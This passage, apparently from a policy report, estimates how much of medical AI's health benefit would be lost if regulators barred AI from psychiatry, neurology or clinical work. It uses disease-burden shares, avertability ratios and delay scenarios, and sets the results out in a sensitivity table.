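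The share forgone is 1 minus the benefit that remains under the restriction divided by the benefit from unrestricted AI. Suppose unrestricted AI averts a tenth of the burden of every disease. Brain conditions cause 16% of DALYs, so AI averts 1.6% of the world's burden there and 8.4% elsewhere, or 10% in all. If the restriction removes the whole 1.6%, the share forgone is 1 − 8.4/10 = 16%.

If AI averted half of every disease's burden instead, the two parts would be 8% and 42%, and the share forgone would still be 16%. The share therefore depends only on how much medical AI helps brain conditions compared with other diseases, not on how powerful it turns out to be. More powerful AI would increase the number of DALYs lost, from 45 million a year if it averts a tenth of the burden to 224 million if it averts half.

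### Barring AI from psychiatry and neurology

The 16% covers mental disorders, headache, dementia, self-harm and stroke, for which GBD 2023 gives direct counts. Including the causes with only rougher estimates would raise it to 18% or 19%. If AI helps equally with every cause of disease burden and the middle exclusion removes all of its help with the brain, the share forgone equals the burden share, 16%.

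If brain conditions are half as avertable as other diseases, *r* can be 0.5 for brain conditions and 1 for everything else, since only their ratio affects the share forgone. The brain part of the benefit is then 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08, the rest is 0.84, and the share forgone is 0.08 / 0.92 = 8.7%. If brain conditions are one and a half times as avertable as other diseases, the brain part is 0.24 and the share forgone is 0.24 / 1.08 = 22%.

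Each of these ratios has some support. Psychiatry's share of recent drug approvals is about half its share of the burden, which fits the lower ratio. The higher ratio is close to the estimate that an extra pound buys 1.4 times as much health in British mental health research as in a field whose funding matches its burden. The case for a high ratio is also stronger in diseases of old age, where a treatment can do a great deal without curing anyone. The World Economic Forum's *The Human Advantage* (2026) cites an estimate that delaying the onset of Alzheimer's disease by five years would make it 41% less common in 2050, because many people would die of something else first. But the best evidence so far is for lecanemab, which slows decline by about five months.

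Estimates of what existing treatments could do suggest a ratio closer to one. McKinsey's *How scaling care can reduce disease burden* estimates that wider use of known treatments could remove up to 35% of the world's disease burden in 2050, and gives 41% for mental and substance use disorders. Dividing 41 by 35 gives a ratio of about 1.2, which would be the right figure if AI mainly helped to deliver existing care. If AI mainly helped to discover new treatments, the burden that existing care can't remove would matter more. That share is 59% for these disorders and 65% overall, a ratio of 0.9. Neither calculation measures how much AI would achieve, but they give no reason to expect an extreme ratio for psychiatry.

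The restriction may also leave some of the brain benefit intact. If research in other fields still delivers 30% of it, and AI helps equally everywhere, the share forgone falls to 0.16 × 0.7 = 11%. The 30% is a generous assumption. The Milken Institute (2025), an American think tank, links modifiable risks to 80% of the DALYs from stroke, up to 45% of dementia cases and 21% of major depression. Applied to the GBD counts, these come to about 126 million, 18 million and 10 million DALYs, or 34% of the brain total. Prevention achieves much less than that in practice, and most of the 30% would have to come from preventing strokes.

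The estimate also depends on which diseases are excluded. If only GBD's mental disorders are excluded (the narrow exclusion), the first calculation gives 6%. If psychiatry is also half as avertable as the rest of medicine, it gives 3%, about the same as psychiatry's share of recent approvals. The widest published definition of brain conditions gives 24%, but this includes what the World Economic Forum calls "associated" burden, probably harm from other diseases that brain conditions make worse. McKinsey attributes 107 million DALYs of this kind to mental and substance use disorders. Much of this burden is heart disease, which AI could still work on. Removing the 107 million DALYs would lower the 24% to about 20%.

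### Adding clinical medicine

The broad exclusion also reduces the benefit for conditions outside the brain. If AI helps equally in every field, all of the brain benefit is lost, and other fields keep 70% of theirs, then the remaining benefit is 0.84 × 0.7 = 0.588 of the total, so the share forgone is 41%. If other fields keep only half, the remainder is 0.42 and the share forgone is 58%.

No study supports 70% or 50% in particular, and the earlier evidence on clinical work allows a much wider range. If the only effect outside the brain were a delay of two and a half years for each new drug, patients would keep 87.5% of the benefit there over twenty years, and the total loss would be 26.5%. That assumes no loss from keeping AI out of diagnosis and care. In the simple model of drug development, where AI doubles the work that each dollar buys but only in the laboratory, patients would keep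 about 24% of the gain, and the total loss would be 80%. The 80% figure is too pessimistic if AI designs drugs that fail less often.

Keeping AI out of clinical work loses as much health benefit as keeping it away from every brain condition when 0.84 × (1 − *k*) = 0.16, or when *k* is about 81%. At that point, other fields lose about 19% of their benefit and the total loss is 32%. Delays alone could cause the 19% loss, because over twenty years it is equivalent to receiving every treatment 3.8 years late.

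### Which assumption matters most

Each result in the table holds only under the assumptions in its row. "Relative avertability" is *r* for the brain conditions divided by *r* for everything else.

| Exclusion | Burden share of excluded conditions | Relative avertability | Benefit retained for these conditions | Benefit retained elsewhere | Share forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 6% | 1 | 0% | 100% | 6% |
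| Middle | 16% | 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 8.7% |
| Middle | 16% | 1 | 30% | 100% | 11% |
| Middle | 16% | 1 | 0% | 100% | 16% |
| Middle | 16% | 1.5 | 0% | 100% | 22% |
| Middle, widest definition | 24% | 1 | 0% | 100% | 24% |
| Broad | 16% | 1 | 0% | 87.5% | 26.5% |
| Broad | 16% | 1 | 0% | 81% | 32% |
| Broad | 16% | 1 | 0% | 70% | 41% |
| Broad | 16% | 1 | 0% | 50% | 58% |
| Broad | 16% | 1 | 0% | 24% | 80% |

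The estimate depends most on retention outside the brain, because the rest of medicine deals with more than five times as much disease. Each ten-point drop in retention there adds 8.4 percentage points to the loss, compared with 1.6 for the brain. Lowering retention outside the brain from 100% to 50% therefore adds 42 points, while lowering brain retention from 30% to zero adds 5. Changing the burden share from 6% to 24% adds 18 points, and changing relative avertability from 0.5 to 1.5 adds about 13.

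Once a regulator has decided on the broad exclusion, exempting mammogram readers, laboratory measurements and similar uses would recover 17 points if it raised retention outside the brain from 70% to 90%. Lifting the ban on brain research completely would recover at most 16.

Under the middle exclusion, work outside the brain continues, so the main uncertainty is which diseases the rule covers, and errors in measuring their burden matter less. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries* and the GBD study of mental disorders give uncertainty intervals for the five causes that make up the 16%. If the errors are independent and the world total is right, the combined range is about 14% to 19%. Errors that affect several causes at once, such as disability weights that are too low, would widen this range.

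The middle exclusion could forgo half of AI's benefit only if brain conditions were more than five times as avertable as other diseases. If AI averted half of all brain disease, it would have to avert less than a tenth of all other disease, and nothing in the record of drug development suggests such a gap. With nothing retained, the loss would fall below 5% only if brain conditions were less than about 0.28 times as avertable as the rest. That is easier to imagine, since AI companies have so far concentrated on cancer and produced little for the brain.

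### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts each field separately, but treating one disease can reduce another. Someone who recovers from depression may exercise more and take their heart medication. If the restriction meant that AI could reduce none of McKinsey's 107 million indirect DALYs, the first middle result would rise from 16% to about 20%. That is an upper limit, because a better heart drug could prevent some of the same deaths.

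Adjusting *k* can capture part of this. Bodily diseases that depend on behaviour might lose 5% to 10% of their benefit under the middle exclusion. If 30% of the brain benefit is retained, the share forgone would then be 15% to 20%, so the two adjustments roughly cancel at the lower end.

Retention can also exceed 100%. If companies that had planned to use AI on depression used it on diabetes instead, diabetes patients would benefit from the restriction. An extra 5% of benefit outside the brain would reduce the middle estimate of the loss from 16% to 12%. The gain from switching depends on whether the other fields are short of computing power and staff. If they are waiting for trial results, more AI would add little.

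DALYs do not count the economic benefits of better health. Brain conditions are associated with $1.22 trillion in lost income and $1.14 trillion in direct healthcare costs, according to MIMS. Relatives who care for someone with dementia often give up paid work, and dementia DALYs don't include that loss. Since many brain conditions disable people for years without killing them, the economic share forgone could well be larger than the health share.

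However, some of the large sums in this field only express the same health loss in money. *Quantifying the global burden of mental disorders and their economic value* (Arias, Saxena and Verguet, 2022) estimates that the losses range from 4% of GDP in the east of sub-Saharan Africa to twice that share in the rich countries of North America. These figures are DALYs multiplied by GDP per head, so adding them to a loss in DALYs would count the same illness twice.

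The loss would also differ between groups. If AI helps equally with every disease and the excluded fields get none of the benefit, the share of the benefit each group loses equals those fields' share of its disease burden. For the narrow exclusion, this is about 15% among 10- to 19-year-olds, compared with 6% across all ages. For the middle exclusion, it is 21% in Norway, compared with 16% worldwide, counting the same five causes.

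The broad exclusion could reverse the difference between rich and poor countries, so that poor countries lose the larger share of the benefit. Brain conditions make up a smaller part of the burden in poor countries, but those countries also have fewer doctors to do the work AI would have done. A country that kept only half of the benefit for non-brain conditions would lose half of the total even if none of its people had a brain condition.

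### The cost of a ten-year delay

Brain conditions cause about 448 million DALYs a year, or 16% of the 2.80 billion total. If AI would avert a tenth of these, each year of a temporary restriction results in 44.8 million avoidable DALYs, and a ten-year restriction results in about 448 million. At roughly 30 years of life lost per death, the ten-year figure equals the health lost in 15 million deaths, though much of it would be disability among people who survive.

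The 10% share is an assumption, but the World Economic Forum has used it too. It estimates that innovation addressing 10% of the brain burden that existing care leaves untouched could avert another 54 million DALYs by 2050. That is close to the 44.8 million estimated here if it is a yearly figure, as it appears to be.

The calculation assumes that the burden stays constant and that people without AI do not find the same treatments during the wait. AI need not deliver its full benefit at once. Suppose the benefit would grow steadily from zero to 44.8 million DALYs a year over ten years. With a ten-year delay, patients lose 224 million DALYs in the first decade. In the second decade, they get the growing benefit instead of the full one and lose another 224 million. The total is still 448 million, but half of the loss comes after the restriction ends.

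This estimate assumes that AI averts a tenth of the disease burden in every field, starting immediately. Delaying only its work on the brain by ten years would forgo 8% of AI's total health benefit over twenty years, or 3.2% over fifty. Banning that work permanently would forgo 16%.

Diseases other than brain conditions cause about 2.35 billion DALYs a year. If AI could avert a tenth of that, or 235 million DALYs a year, and a ban on AI in trials delayed all of this benefit by two and a half years, the loss would be about 590 million DALYs. That is more than the loss from keeping AI out of work on brain conditions for a decade.
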